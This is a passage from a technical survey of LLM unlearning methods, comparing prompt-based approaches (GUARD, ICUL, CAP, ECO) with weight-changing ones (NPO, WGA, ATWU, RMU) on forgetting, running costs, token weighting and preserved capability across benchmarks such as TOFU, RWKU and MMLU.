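where $t_{n+1}$ is the next token and a lower cost is better. The penalty $P_{\text{token}}$ is infinite if the text matches a forbidden phrase. The penalty $P_{\text{meaning}}$ depends on how similar the last word is in meaning to a forbidden one and becomes infinite above a threshold of 0.5.

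After "was born in the city of", the model may give "Lisbon" a probability of 0.9, which would normally give it a score of 0.1 (lower is better). The penalty for exact matches makes that score infinite, so GUARD drops that version. "Oslo", with a probability of 0.001, scores 6.9 plus a small similarity penalty and may now be chosen. The similarity penalty also catches inexact variants of the secret, though it could rule out other cities whose names are too close in meaning to "Lisbon".

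Deng and colleagues tested GUARD on TOFU's 1% split with three models. ROUGE-L recall on the forget set was very close to the retrained model's, at 0.39 against 0.41 on Llama-2-7B, 0.42 against 0.43 on Phi-1.5 and 0.43 against 0.42 on OPT-2.7B. Forget quality was 0.16 on the first two models and 0.40 on the third, so GUARD's results did not differ significantly from the retrained model's. An output filter reduced recall to zero, but its forget quality on Llama-2-7B was only 0.0002, because a refusal looks nothing like a retrained model's answer.

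GUARD's lead over the other methods is less certain. In this comparison, NPO scored just 0.003 for forget quality on Llama-2-7B, although Zhang and colleagues had found that it scored close to the maximum on the same split with the chat version of that model. The comparison also leaves out ECO, which scored close to 1 on that split according to Liu and colleagues.

GUARD, ICUL and a fixed instruction all left model utility unchanged to four decimal places, even though the last two normally alter every query. Deng and colleagues probably applied those two only to forget queries, which amounts to giving them a perfect gate. This fits the error arithmetic, since even a crude intervention does not harm answers to other queries if the gate never makes a mistake.

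### Which methods work on closed models

Only some prompt-based unlearning methods work on closed models. The table shows what each one changes and what access it needs to the model whose knowledge it suppresses.

| Method | What it changes | Queries affected | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICUL | Text before the query | All | Text only |
| Fixed instruction | Text before the query | All | Text only |
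| CAP | Text before the query | All | Text only |
| SPUL | Embeddings before the query | All | Embeddings, plus gradients for training |
| Input filter | Instruction sent with the query | Flagged | Text only |
| Output filter | Finished answer | Flagged | Text only |
| ECO | Embeddings of the query | Flagged | Embeddings |
| GUARD | Choice of each next token | Flagged | Activations and token probabilities |

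The company that runs a model can use SPUL, ECO or GUARD even if it keeps the weights secret, but a customer who reaches the model only through a chat window or an ordinary text interface can't. Bhaila and colleagues acknowledge that SPUL needs the model's weights to compute gradients, although it never changes them.

### Running costs

These methods take less memory to set up than retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran ICUL on Llama-2-7B with a 32-gigabyte graphics card, while gradient ascent needed an 80-gigabyte one. The time saved can be much smaller. SPUL trained about 1.2 million parameters instead of 6.74 billion, but each pass through the film reviews took about 1,020 seconds of computing, roughly the same as NPO, because it still had to backpropagate through the whole model.

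Prompt-based unlearning, however, adds some work to every query for as long as the model is in use, whereas changing the weights is done once and adds no work to later queries. CAP has to run its small model before the large one can start, which adds a delay, and its prefixes take up some of the prompt space. An output filter has to read every answer. ECO's classifier also runs on every query, but the computation it needs doesn't grow with the size of the main model. GUARD adds beam search, which takes more computation than writing a single answer, but only for flagged queries.

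ICUL's prompt grows fastest with the number of deletion requests, because it includes every forget example. If each example takes 30 tokens, a prompt with 20 forget examples and six correct ones adds 780 tokens to every query. Forgetting the 400 question-answer pairs in TOFU's 10% split would add about 12,000 tokens, roughly three times Llama-2's context window. Pawelczyk and colleagues concede that their design can't handle large deletion requests.

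SPUL's prompt stays the same length however much it has to suppress, but the developer has to retrain it for each new request. An output filter's instruction that lists the forgotten names gets longer with each request, and the filter may become less reliable. When Thaker and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as an output filter on TOFU, the share of retained questions answered correctly fell from 75% with two forgotten authors to 10% with ten. A trained classifier avoided most of this loss.

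Gate errors can also add up. Suppose a developer trains a separate gate for each request, and each gate wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary queries. If their errors are independent, 100 gates together flag about 9.5%. If each wrongly flagged query loses 60 points, the collateral loss rises from 0.06 points with one gate to 5.7 points with 100. A single gate retrained on all the requests might do better, but the developer would have to keep the forget sets to train it. GUARD also needs the forgotten answers whenever it runs, which may be hard to reconcile with a request to erase them.

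Pawelczyk et al. and Thaker et al. both suggest using prompts to hide the data temporarily, until the developer can update or retrain the model. This would also keep the drawbacks from accumulating, since each new version of the model could start with an empty list of requests.

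## Whether the choice of tokens or the shape of the loss does the work

If a token-level method beats published NPO, the improvement could come from its choice of tokens or from a penalty that weakens separately on each token. The two are easy to confuse because a loss can weight each token separately without distinguishing a secret from a function word. Wu and Zhou observe that these weights depend on the model's confidence and don't identify the tokens that carry the knowledge.

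### Weights that follow a token's probability

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* studies the effect of each training step with a quantity called the *gradient effect*, or G-effect:

$$e = \nabla_\theta R(\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary prediction loss on some set of data. A step of size $\eta$ that lowers the forget loss changes $R$ by about $-\eta e$, an approximation that holds only for small steps. Ideally, $e$ should be strongly negative on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting the forgotten answers, and zero or positive on retained data.

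For gradient ascent on TOFU's 5% split with Llama-2-7B, $e$ was negative on both sets. Before about the 20th of 60 steps, the forgetting could still exceed the damage. Between steps 20 and 40 both effects grew enormously, and the damage to retained data matched or exceeded the forgetting. The paper traces this to the factor $1/p$ in

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

which it calls the *inverse confidence*. It passed $10^{17}$ around step 30. That number overstates the push on any one token, because $\nabla_\theta\, p$ shrinks as $p$ does. The derivative of $p$ with respect to the token's own logit is $p(1-p)$, so multiplying by $1/p$ gives the $1-p$ of the earlier calculation, which never exceeds 1. The factor does its harm by cancelling a reduction that would otherwise have let the training die down.

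*Confidence weighting* restores that reduction by scaling each token's penalty by a power of its current probability. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} p_i^{\,b}\,\log p_i\right]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th answer token and $b$ is a positive constant. If training treats the weight $p_i^b$ as a fixed number at each step, the push on the token's logit is $p_i^b(1-p_i)$. With $b = 1$, "Lisbon" receives a push of 0.09 at its starting probability of 0.9, and only 0.002 when its probability has fallen to 0.002. Gradient ascent would still be pushing with a strength of 0.998. The paper describes the mechanism as a form of early stopping.

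However, WGA doesn't concentrate its push on the secret. At the start, each of the 19 structural tokens has a probability of 0.95 and receives a push of 0.0475, so together they receive 91% of the total, compared with 90% under gradient ascent. The weights become even less useful for identifying the secret as training continues. Once the probability of "Lisbon" has fallen to 0.002, that token has the smallest weight in the answer, while the structural tokens keep weights near 0.95 if the retain loss has preserved them.

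Token-wise NPO (TNPO) applies NPO's weight to each token instead of to the whole answer:

$$w_i = \frac{2\,p_i^{\beta}}{p_i^{\beta} + p_{i,\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

Every token starts with a weight of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the weight of "Lisbon" falls to about 0.004 by the time its probability is 0.002, and a structural token whose probability hasn't changed keeps its weight of 1. The paper's own examples show the same problem. In a forget answer that names the Irwin Literary Prize, TNPO gave a small weight to the first piece of "Irwin" and a relatively large one to "his".

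Despite this, the per-token weights improved the results considerably. On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-2-7B, extraction strength started at 0.83 on both the forget set and the retained data. All runs used a KL retain loss. NPO reduced extraction strength to 0.14 on the forget set but also to 0.13 on the retained data. TNPO reduced it to 0.02 on the forget set and 0.45 on the retained data, and WGA to 0.03 and 0.66. TNPO and NPO use the same formula for the weight, although with different values of $\beta$. A method can therefore gain much of its advantage over published NPO by letting the penalty fade token by token, without trying to identify the secret.

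Forget quality doesn't confirm this ranking. On the 5% split with Llama-2-7B, the p-value was about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for NPO, $8 \times 10^{-8}$ for WGA and $10^{-14}$ for TNPO, which was the same as before unlearning. All three failed the test, but NPO came closest to the retrained model. With the smaller Phi-1.5 on the same split, WGA and TNPO passed but NPO failed.

### Where the saturated loss stops

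Yüce and colleagues treat $p^b \log p$ as a single function of the token's probability $p$, with its minimum at $p = e^{-1/b}$. This is 0.37 for $b = 1$ and 0.14 for $b = 0.5$. Below that probability, the gradient changes sign and raises $p$ again, so in theory a smaller $b$ means more forgetting.

The values of $b$ that worked best don't fit this account. Tuning on TOFU gave $b = 2.14$ for WGA and $b = 7$ for ATWU, the method that learns its token weights during unlearning. The corresponding minima are at 0.63 and 0.87. A model that gave "Lisbon" a probability of 0.87 would still answer the question correctly, yet ATWU removed most of the answers it was supposed to. This is probably because the training code treats $p^b$ as a fixed weight at each step. The push to lower the probability would then weaken as the probability falls but never reverse, so training wouldn't stop at the formula's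 minimum.

### A trial with hand-labelled tokens

In *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects. They distinguished *saturation*, which puts more weight on tokens the model hasn't yet forgotten, from *importance*, which puts more weight on tokens that carry the content. To test importance directly, they labelled the tokens in TOFU by hand. Four people reviewed each example, and a label was kept if at least half agreed.

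Their importance weight was normally 0.7 for a labelled token and 0.3 for any other. Their saturation weight was $p/(p + 1)$, which falls towards zero as the model forgets the token. They also multiplied the two weights together, using importance weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows extraction strength, which should be high on retained data and low on the forget set.

| Weights | Phi-1.5, retained | Phi-1.5, forget | Llama-2-7B, retained | Llama-2-7B, forget |
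|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.408 | 0.092 |
| Saturation | 0.128 | 0.006 | 0.386 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0.171 | 0.033 | 0.428 | 0.065 |

In these runs, importance weighting led to more retention and saturation weighting to more forgetting, although the accompanying text describes the opposite pattern. Combining the two led to slightly more retention than either weighting alone, but less forgetting than saturation weighting alone.

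This was a weak test of selection, because the importance weights favoured the labelled tokens without excluding the others. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the structural tokens in the Dostan answer would still receive 86% of the initial push, compared with 90% when all tokens count equally. We can therefore infer little about what exact selection could do from the small benefit of combining the weights.

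Yang and colleagues also found that the model tended to assign lower probabilities to the labelled tokens. They therefore replaced the hand labels with the weight $(1-p)^b$, which is large for unlikely tokens, and used $p^b$ for saturation, as WGA does. Their method, SatImp, combines the two weights, with a separate exponent for each. They also found that the weights of both NPO and SimNPO behave like saturation, which contradicts a suggestion in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* that NPO concentrates on key tokens.

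### Changing one thing at a time

Yüce and colleagues ran a more precise test on TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They penalised only the tokens that Zhou and colleagues had labelled as forget-specific using ChatGPT, and compared plain gradient ascent with the saturated loss on those tokens. WGA uses the saturated loss without token selection. GradDiff, whose result is in the paper's appendix, uses neither.

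GPT-5.4 mini judged the answers. Each forget question's score is the worst case over several paraphrases, with and without retained question-answer pairs in the prompt as a hint. In the table, judged forgetting is the percentage fall in this score from the original model's level. The next column gives the corresponding fall on the retain set, and the net score is judged forgetting minus the retain-set fall, ideally 100.

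| Forget loss | Tokens penalised | Judged forgetting | Fall on retain set | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | All | 37.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Plain gradient ascent | Labelled only | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| Saturated | All | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Saturated | Labelled only | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |

Selection alone added 14.7 points to the net score, and the saturated loss alone added 16.7. If the two effects were additive, the net score in the last row would be 56.2. It was 30 points higher, so almost half of the total improvement appeared only when both changes were present. Selection added three times as much with the saturated loss as without it.

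Nearly all of this extra benefit was in forgetting. On the retain set, selection reduced the damage by 5.1 points and saturation reduced it by 4.5. If the two reductions added up, using both would leave a drop of 3.4 points, and the actual drop was 3.9. This suggests that the sequence-level and token-level advocates each identified a real source of collateral damage, and that the two sources were about equally large.

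The hyperparameters suggest why the changes reinforce each other. Tuning set the forget weight to 0.12 and the retain weight to 0.80 for GradDiff, and to 1.16 and 0.79 for WGA. Plain gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of "Lisbon" after the model has forgotten it, so a developer has to keep the forget loss weak, even with perfect labels. A saturated loss can be stronger, but without token selection much of that strength goes into opposing the retain loss on words like "of". Only the combination lets a developer train strongly against "Lisbon" and have the pressure stop once the model has forgotten it. Because the settings differ, the rows of the table differ in more than the formula for the loss.

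Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are less certain. An earlier version of the code, using the same basic method, gave ATWU a net score of 66.6 instead of 78.1. The separate effects of selection and saturation aren't much larger than that 11.5-point gap, but their 30-point interaction is. The judge seems less of a concern, because its ratings matched those of human annotators on about 96% of a sample of 440 answers.

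### How well each signal finds the labelled tokens

A developer with a real removal request usually has no such labels and has to estimate which tokens matter. Yüce and colleagues tested several signals against the ChatGPT labels using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen forget-specific token in an answer scores higher than a randomly chosen structural one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 100, and a random one has 50.

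| Signal | AUROC | Forget loss | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two language models | 54 to 63 | Plain | 27.2 |
| Difference between two n-gram models | 54 to 63 | Plain | 39.7 |
| Entropy | 67 to 68 | Plain | 39.4 |
| Nouns | 67 to 68 | Distillation | 35.4 |
| Saturation (WGA) | 33 | Saturated | 41.5 |
| Importance (SatImp) | 67 to 68 | Saturated | 60.7 |
| Learned scorer (ATWU) | 75 | Saturated, with the score in the exponent | 78.1 |

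Saturation scored below chance because it gives less weight to less predictable tokens, and forget-specific tokens tend to be less predictable than the words around them. SatImp's importance weight ranks tokens in the reverse order, since $1-p$ falls as $p$ rises. This would explain why the two AUROC values add up to about 100.

WGA nevertheless beat every method in the table that used plain gradient ascent. Its weights can help without identifying the secret, because they reduce the penalty on "Lisbon" once the model has forgotten it, while the retain loss repairs much of the damage to the structural words. A ranking test counts the low weight on "Lisbon" as an error, although that low weight prevents further harm.

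Better token selection brought no clear benefit under plain gradient ascent, where the n-gram signal scored 39.7, entropy 39.4 and the labels 39.5. But under the saturated loss, scores ranged from 41.5 without selection to 86.2 with the labels. Even then, a higher AUROC didn't always lead to a higher score. ATWU's learned scorer ranks tokens better than SatImp's importance weight, but with the ordinary saturated loss it scored 58.5, slightly below SatImp's 60.7.

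The last 19.6 points of ATWU's score came from putting the token's score into the exponent of the loss, while keeping the same kind of scorer. By the formula, a smaller exponent makes the penalty fade later, although the change is meant to soften updates for uncertain tokens. For a token with a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.5, the total weight with $b = 7$ rises from 0.004 to 0.044. The results are consistent with stronger updates, because judged forgetting rose from 61.9 to 84.4 and the drop on the retain set grew from 3.4 to 6.3.

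An AUROC of 75 is still far from exact. In the Dostan answer, it would correspond to about five of the 19 structural tokens scoring higher than "Lisbon". The labels are also an imperfect standard, because both the four-way comparison and the ranking test rely on ChatGPT alone to mark which tokens are forget-specific.

Two further tests, both with the earlier code, show how much the selector matters once the loss is saturated. In the first test, Yüce and colleagues froze the finished scorer from one ATWU run and repeated the unlearning from the start, which gave a net score of 71.6. A frozen scorer trained only on the original model gave 26.1. The original model predicts its memorised answers almost perfectly, so the scorer can learn little from it. In the second, they removed the penalty that keeps the average token weight near a chosen level. The scorer then failed to settle on a small set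 of tokens, and judged forgetting stayed between 49 and 52, close to the 50.0 of WGA, which does not select tokens.

### Other losses, models and forget sets

Selection also helped other losses. On RWKU, Yüce and colleagues removed ten public figures from Phi-3 Mini and added learned token weights to three sequence-level losses. The net score rose from 0 to 6.4 for DPO, from 8.5 to 18.9 for NPO and from 22.1 to 37.8 for SimNPO. For DPO and NPO, they rescaled the weights to sum to the number of tokens in the text, so a smaller total weight on the forget loss can't explain those two gains. It might explain the gains from Wu and Zhou's hard selection.

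The choice of loss still made the larger difference. WGA, which does not select tokens, scored 51.9 on the same task, well above SimNPO with selection. Plain GradDiff scored 45.2 and full ATWU 58.7, so saturation and learned selection each added about 7 points on real public figures. Saturation alone did not guarantee a good result, since NPO also saturates and scored 8.5.

How much token choice and loss shape each contribute also depends on the model and the size of the forget set. On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GradDiff scored 22.4, WGA 62.1 and ATWU 91.7. Changing the loss alone added about 40 points on this model, versus 17 on the 1B model. On the 1% split with the 1B model, GradDiff scored 0.3 and WGA 0, so saturation didn't help. ATWU scored 29.5, far below DPO's 72.2.

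A method can also do well without selecting tokens or penalising their probabilities. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations for every token of the forget text, scored 85.9 on the 10% split with the 8B model. It had done much worse on TOFU in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, and Yüce and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning, particularly of the layer that RMU disrupts. Comparison with an untuned baseline can make either token selection or a new loss look more useful than it is.

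## Which family keeps general capability

Advocates of prompt-based unlearning expect it to preserve general capability best, because it doesn't change the weights. Testing this requires running several methods on the same model and asking it the same questions afterwards. Wang et al., Liu et al. and Deng et al. each compared prompt-based methods with methods that change the weights. Yüce et al. compared nine weight-changing methods with one another. Each group included its own method in the comparison, and that method did best on most measures.

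### Prompts that reach every query

The 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues covers the most prompt-based methods, including their own CAP. They measured forgetting on RWKU and WMDP, and general capability on MMLU. The two weight-changing methods they tested were NPO and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on random answers to the forget questions and a KL penalty on ordinary text. On GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, they ran only methods that work through text. The table gives MMLU accuracy, in percent, after unlearning on WMDP.

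| Method | What it changes | Zephyr-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Nothing | 54.1 | 79.5 | 84.7 | 84.5 |
| NPO | Weights | 48.6 | 71.2 | – | – |
| LLMU | Weights | 47.8 | 75.9 | – | – |
| Fixed instruction | Prompt | 47.8 | 66.8 | 80.1 | 79.8 |
| ICUL | Prompt | 44.5 | 69.1 | 81.5 | 79.9 |
| SPUL | Prompt embeddings | 50.6 | 70.7 | – | – |
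| CAP | Prompt | 51.5 | 75.9 | 80.6 | 82.4 |
| ECO | Embeddings of flagged queries | 58.9 | – | – | – |

ICUL and the fixed instruction don't change any weights, but they reduced general accuracy more than NPO did on both of the smaller models. ICUL lost 9.6 points on Zephyr and 10.4 on Qwen, while NPO lost 5.5 and 8.3. The loss was larger on RWKU, where ICUL lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 79.5% to 57.4%. Even with unchanged weights, a model can get worse at algebra or history if a page of mislabelled examples comes before every question.

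ICUL caused no such loss in the tests by Deng and colleagues, who probably put its examples only in front of forget queries.

CAP also generates a prefix for every query, but it lost only 2.6 points on Zephyr and 3.6 on Qwen. It also removed more of the targeted knowledge than the weight-changing methods. Biosecurity accuracy on Zephyr fell from 63.7% to 24.8% with CAP, compared with 43.1% with NPO and 56.1% with LLMU. CAP's advantage on general capability was less consistent. LLMU matched it on Qwen after WMDP, and after RWKU, NPO (77.2%) and LLMU (76.4%) both kept slightly more of Qwen's accuracy than CAP (75.5%). NPO again removed less of the targeted knowledge. A score averaging four measures of similarity to the reference answers fell from 66.4 to 32.6 with NPO and to 9.4 with CAP.

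ICUL's examples did less damage to the two large models. After unlearning on WMDP, GPT-4.1 lost 3.2 points with ICUL and DeepSeek-V3 lost 4.6. GPT-4.1 lost slightly more with CAP than with ICUL. Larger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant text in a prompt. But on RWKU the order reversed for GPT-4.1, which lost 7.8 points with ICUL and 1.4 with CAP.

### Entries that don't fit

ECO's MMLU score on Zephyr is 4.8 points higher than the model's score before unlearning. ECO does not alter unflagged questions, so it cannot improve the model's MMLU score. Liu and colleagues reported the same WMDP and MMLU scores for ECO on Zephyr in 2024, but in their tests the model scored 58.9% on MMLU before unlearning. Wang and colleagues probably reused those results and measured the starting score themselves under different conditions. If so, ECO lost nothing, and the apparent gain comes from the difference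 in test conditions.

ICUL cut Zephyr's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 45.8% to 15.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. With nearly 2,000 questions, a guesser's score would vary by about one point, so chance can't explain a nine-point gap. The model may still have identified the right options and chosen others, or it may often have failed to give a usable answer, since the instructions called for a single letter and nothing else. In the second case, part of ICUL's loss on MMLU may also come from badly formatted answers instead of lost ability.

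The settings for NPO make its results hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 0.05, 250 times the rate they used for LLMU, although both methods updated the same kind of small added modules. They also set $\beta$ to 10. Under NPO's formula, the weight on an answer's gradient then drops to about 0.00009 of its starting value once the answer's log-probability has fallen by 1, so training takes very large steps and then stops almost immediately. Yüce and colleagues searched for good settings and arrived at a $\beta$ of 0.10 on TOFU and 0.07 on RWKU. NPO's losses in the table may therefore reflect these settings more than the effects of changing model weights in general.

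SPUL had an advantage because its retain set during training was MMLU, which was also the benchmark used to measure its general capability. Its MMLU score still fell by 8.8 points on Qwen.

CAP's forgetting scores may also be too good, because its small model may have received the correct answers during testing. The small model's standing instruction has a slot for the correct answer to each question, and the published algorithm uses the same instruction after training. In one printed example, the prefixes identify the correct option by its letter and describe it as a misconception. If the small model had the answers, it could steer the large model away from them, which it couldn't do for a real user's question. CAP would then achieve less forgetting for its small loss of general accuracy than the scores suggest.

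Small leads in this comparison mean little. CAP led SPUL by 0.9 points on Zephyr's MMLU accuracy, but that accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 52.6% when Wang and colleagues varied CAP's settings.

### Gated prompts against changed weights

Liu and colleagues compared ECO with several weight-changing methods on WMDP. Zephyr's MMLU accuracy was 58.9% before unlearning and stayed there with ECO, as expected from a gate that rarely flags ordinary questions. Among the weight-changing methods, RMU kept the most accuracy, at 57.5%, and SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, kept the least, at 40.7%. LLMU scored 44.7%. RMU was 1.4 points below ECO but 16.8 points above SSD, so the choice of weight-changing method mattered far more here than the choice between RMU and a gate.

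The same tests include a fixed instruction added to every prompt, with no gate. On Yi-34B-Chat and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, it lowered general capability more than RMU, which changes the weights. The instruction lowered Yi's MMLU accuracy from 72.8% to 61.0%, while RMU lowered it to 71.0%. On Mixtral, the instruction lowered accuracy by 5.8 points and RMU by 1.6. RMU also removed more biosecurity knowledge from both models, but it barely changed their chemistry scores.

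Deng and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they used the first Harry Potter book as the forget set. Llama-2-7B averaged 56.17% accuracy over nine general benchmarks before unlearning, and their prompt-based methods left that score unchanged. NPO and DPO barely lowered it, to 56.09% and 56.14%, but plain gradient ascent lowered it to 50.88%. Deng and colleagues took the weight-changing results from an earlier paper, so the comparison combines results from separate experiments.

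Weight-changing methods did far worse on the news half of MUSE, which tests knowledge of retained news articles, than on general benchmarks. The score for knowledge the model should keep was 55.2 before unlearning and stayed there for GUARD and the other prompt-based methods. It fell to 40.5 for NPO with a retain loss, to 28.3 for the early token-level method from *Who's Harry Potter?*, and to zero for gradient ascent. The damage from NPO can therefore appear negligible on general benchmarks but serious on material that resembles the forget set.

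A method can preserve the original model's general ability and still fall short of the retrained model. When Liu and colleagues tested ECO on BBC news articles, the version of OLMo-7B never trained on the articles scored 59.2 on general utility. The fine-tuned version scored 53.3, presumably because the extra training had done some harm, and applying ECO left that score unchanged. A prompt-based method can hide what a model learned from the forget set, but it can't undo damage that training on the forget set did to the model's other abilities.

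### Nine weight-changing methods with equal tuning

Yüce and colleagues tuned more carefully than the other three groups did. They tuned every method by Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial's settings based on the results of earlier trials. For TOFU, they ran 50 trials of each method on a model with 1 billion weights, starting from the settings recommended by the method's inventors, then five more on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to set the learning rate. For RWKU, they ran 20 trials, again followed by five to set the learning rate.

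After unlearning, they measured general capability with MMLU, a repetition score and a win rate. The repetition score is based on how often two- and three-token phrases recur in the model's answers to everyday instructions, and a lower score means more repetition. The *win rate* is the percentage of prompts on which the unlearned model's answer got a higher grade than the original model's, with ties counting half, so 50 means the two are equally good. A language model graded the answers without being told which model wrote them. These are the results for the 8B model on TOFU's 10% split.

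| Method | Judged forgetting | Fall on retain set | MMLU | Repetition score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0 | 0 | 66.6 | 546 | 50.0 |
| GradDiff | 39.7 | 17.3 | 66.1 | 545 | 48.0 |
| DPO | 59.5 | 15.0 | 64.3 | 533 | 38.5 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 66.2 | 551 | 48.5 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 65.8 | 541 | 50.5 |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 65.3 | 236 | 11.0 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | 65.3 | 540 | 50.5 |
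| WGA | 66.8 | 4.8 | 66.0 | 550 | 60.0 |
| SatImp | 78.6 | 3.0 | 65.9 | 549 | 53.5 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 66.5 | 558 | 58.0 |

These methods have similar MMLU scores. JensUn and RMU both score 65.3%, although RMU's answers were as good as the original model's and JensUn's lost almost nine in ten comparisons. On MMLU alone, DPO would look the most harmful and JensUn fairly safe.

JensUn's poor result may come partly from the tuning. A single pass of the full evaluation cost about $180 in judging fees, so the search on TOFU used a cheaper target, the gap in extraction strength between the retain and forget sets. That target rewards a model for reciting answers about retained authors but doesn't measure how it handles other requests. The search chose a learning rate 17 times higher than the one JensUn later used on RWKU, where its win rate was 46.5, the highest of any method. Singh and colleagues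 also found in their own tests that its answers were almost as good as the original model's. Tuning all methods equally removes one source of unfairness, but a method can still do badly on a quality that the search didn't measure.

Once tuned, RMU had the smallest drop on the retain set of all nine methods, and its win rate suggests no general harm, even though it acts on every token of the forget text. According to Yüce and colleagues, Singh and colleagues and Dorna and colleagues (2026) also found RMU competitive when they searched for a learning rate for each method. Dorna and colleagues' OpenUnlearning project supplied the starting models and much of the code for these TOFU tests.

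ATWU had the highest net score because it forgot more than RMU (95.2 against 87.2), although RMU kept slightly more about the retained authors. The comparison therefore supports ATWU as the best overall compromise in this setting, but it doesn't show that selecting tokens is necessary to preserve a model's ability.

### Larger losses on real people

Yüce and colleagues found that every method they tested on both benchmarks lost more of the retained knowledge on RWKU than on TOFU. On RWKU, they removed knowledge of ten public figures from Phi-3 Mini. The benchmark has no retain set, so they trained on texts about ten other people to limit the damage. They did not test RMU on RWKU.

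| Method | Judged forgetting | Fall on retain set | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0 | 0 | 70.1 | 50.0 |
| GradDiff | 81.9 | 36.7 | 69.2 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 12.3 | 17.0 | 69.7 | 43.0 |
| NPO | 47.6 | 39.1 | 68.1 | 33.5 |
| SimNPO | 51.8 | 29.7 | 68.8 | 45.5 |
| JensUn | 85.4 | 36.1 | 70.2 | 46.5 |
| WGA | 78.0 | 26.1 | 69.4 | 41.0 |
| SatImp | 77.3 | 29.3 | 69.8 | 40.0 |
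| ATWU | 81.4 | 22.7 | 70.3 | 46.0 |

ATWU again had the best net score, but it reduced the model's performance on knowledge it was supposed to keep by 22.7%, over six times the reduction on TOFU. Only DPO caused a smaller loss, and it removed hardly any of the target knowledge. ATWU's MMLU accuracy, however, rose by 0.2 points. Every method had a win rate below 50.

The losses may be larger partly because the training and test formats differ. The forget set consists of paragraphs about the ten people, while the test consists of questions about them, so the forgetting has to transfer from one format to the other. TOFU uses questions and answers for both training and testing.

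The ranking of the methods also depends on the scoring method. By ROUGE-L recall, RWKU's own measure, performance on neighbouring facts fell by 29% with NPO and 32% with WGA, so NPO looks slightly safer. Scoring by the language-model judge reverses the order, with falls of 39% for NPO and 26% for WGA. SimNPO and ATWU both show a 26% fall by ROUGE-L, but ATWU is seven points ahead by the judge's scores. Yüce and colleagues trust the judge more, partly because a correct answer in different words scores lower on ROUGE-L.

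No method kept the most knowledge in every test. Yüce and colleagues tested methods on TOFU's three splits with an 8B and a 1B model, for six combinations in all. RMU, NPO, SatImp and ATWU each had the smallest fall on the retain set in one combination, and WGA did in two. Some of these methods treat every token alike, and others weight each token separately. A method that forgets little usually does little harm, so a small fall isn't always a success. WGA had the smallest fall on the 5% split with the 1B model, but it lowered the forget score by only 41.5%.

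### What MMLU leaves out

JensUn, on that same split and model, is the clearest example of MMLU's limits. After unlearning, the model's MMLU accuracy rose from 45.1% to 45.4%, even though it had lost 97.3% of its performance on the retained authors and its win rate was 25.

This can happen because such tests compare only the probabilities of the listed options. Yüce and colleagues took whichever of the four options the model rated most likely and never asked it to write anything. Suppose that before unlearning a model gives the correct option, A, a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. Unlearning then damages the model so badly that it gives 0.9 to a meaningless repeated token, 0.04 to A and 0.02 to each of the other options. If the model wrote freely, it would produce gibberish, but A is still the most likely of the four options, so the test counts the answer as correct.

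Other multiple-choice tests have the same weakness. Deng and colleagues report that gradient ascent on OPT-2.7B raised *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from about 16 to about $10^{71}$. At that level the model could no longer write at all, yet its average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell only from 47.6% to 36.7%, and guessing would earn a good part of the remaining score. In the BBC news experiment by Liu and colleagues, gradient difference lowered the utility score only from 53.3 to 41.2, although the share of distinct tokens in the model's output fell from 61% to 1.5%.

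MMLU also averages over 57 subjects, so severe damage to one barely changes the overall score. When Liu and colleagues used RMU to remove law from Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the related subject of jurisprudence fell from 74.1% to 37.0%. If the other 56 subjects had stayed the same and all 57 counted equally, the overall score would have fallen by 0.65 points.

A test of free writing isn't necessarily better. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the fluency of their models' answers, it gave nearly all of them a 4 or a 5. Comparing each answer with the original model's, as the win rate does, seems to reveal more. But a win rate measures how good the answers look to a judge, and a model can write well even after forgetting a good deal. On RWKU, JensUn had a win rate of 46.5 but had lost 36.1% of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

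### What can be ranked

The best-supported ranking is that prompts preserve general capability better when an accurate gate selects which queries receive them than when every query does. This follows from the gate's error rate, and ICUL's differing results with and without an apparent gate are consistent with it. An accurate gate should also do less harm on ordinary queries than any change to the weights, because the original model answers every query the gate doesn't flag. The evidence for this comes mostly from benchmarks such as MMLU, whose questions are usually easy to tell apart from the forget set.

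Prompts without a gate and methods that change weights can't be ranked this way. RMU did less damage than a fixed instruction on Yi-34B-Chat and Mixtral, whereas CAP did less damage than NPO on Zephyr and Qwen, although that second comparison used the doubtful settings described above. Each family includes methods that do much more damage than the best method in the other.

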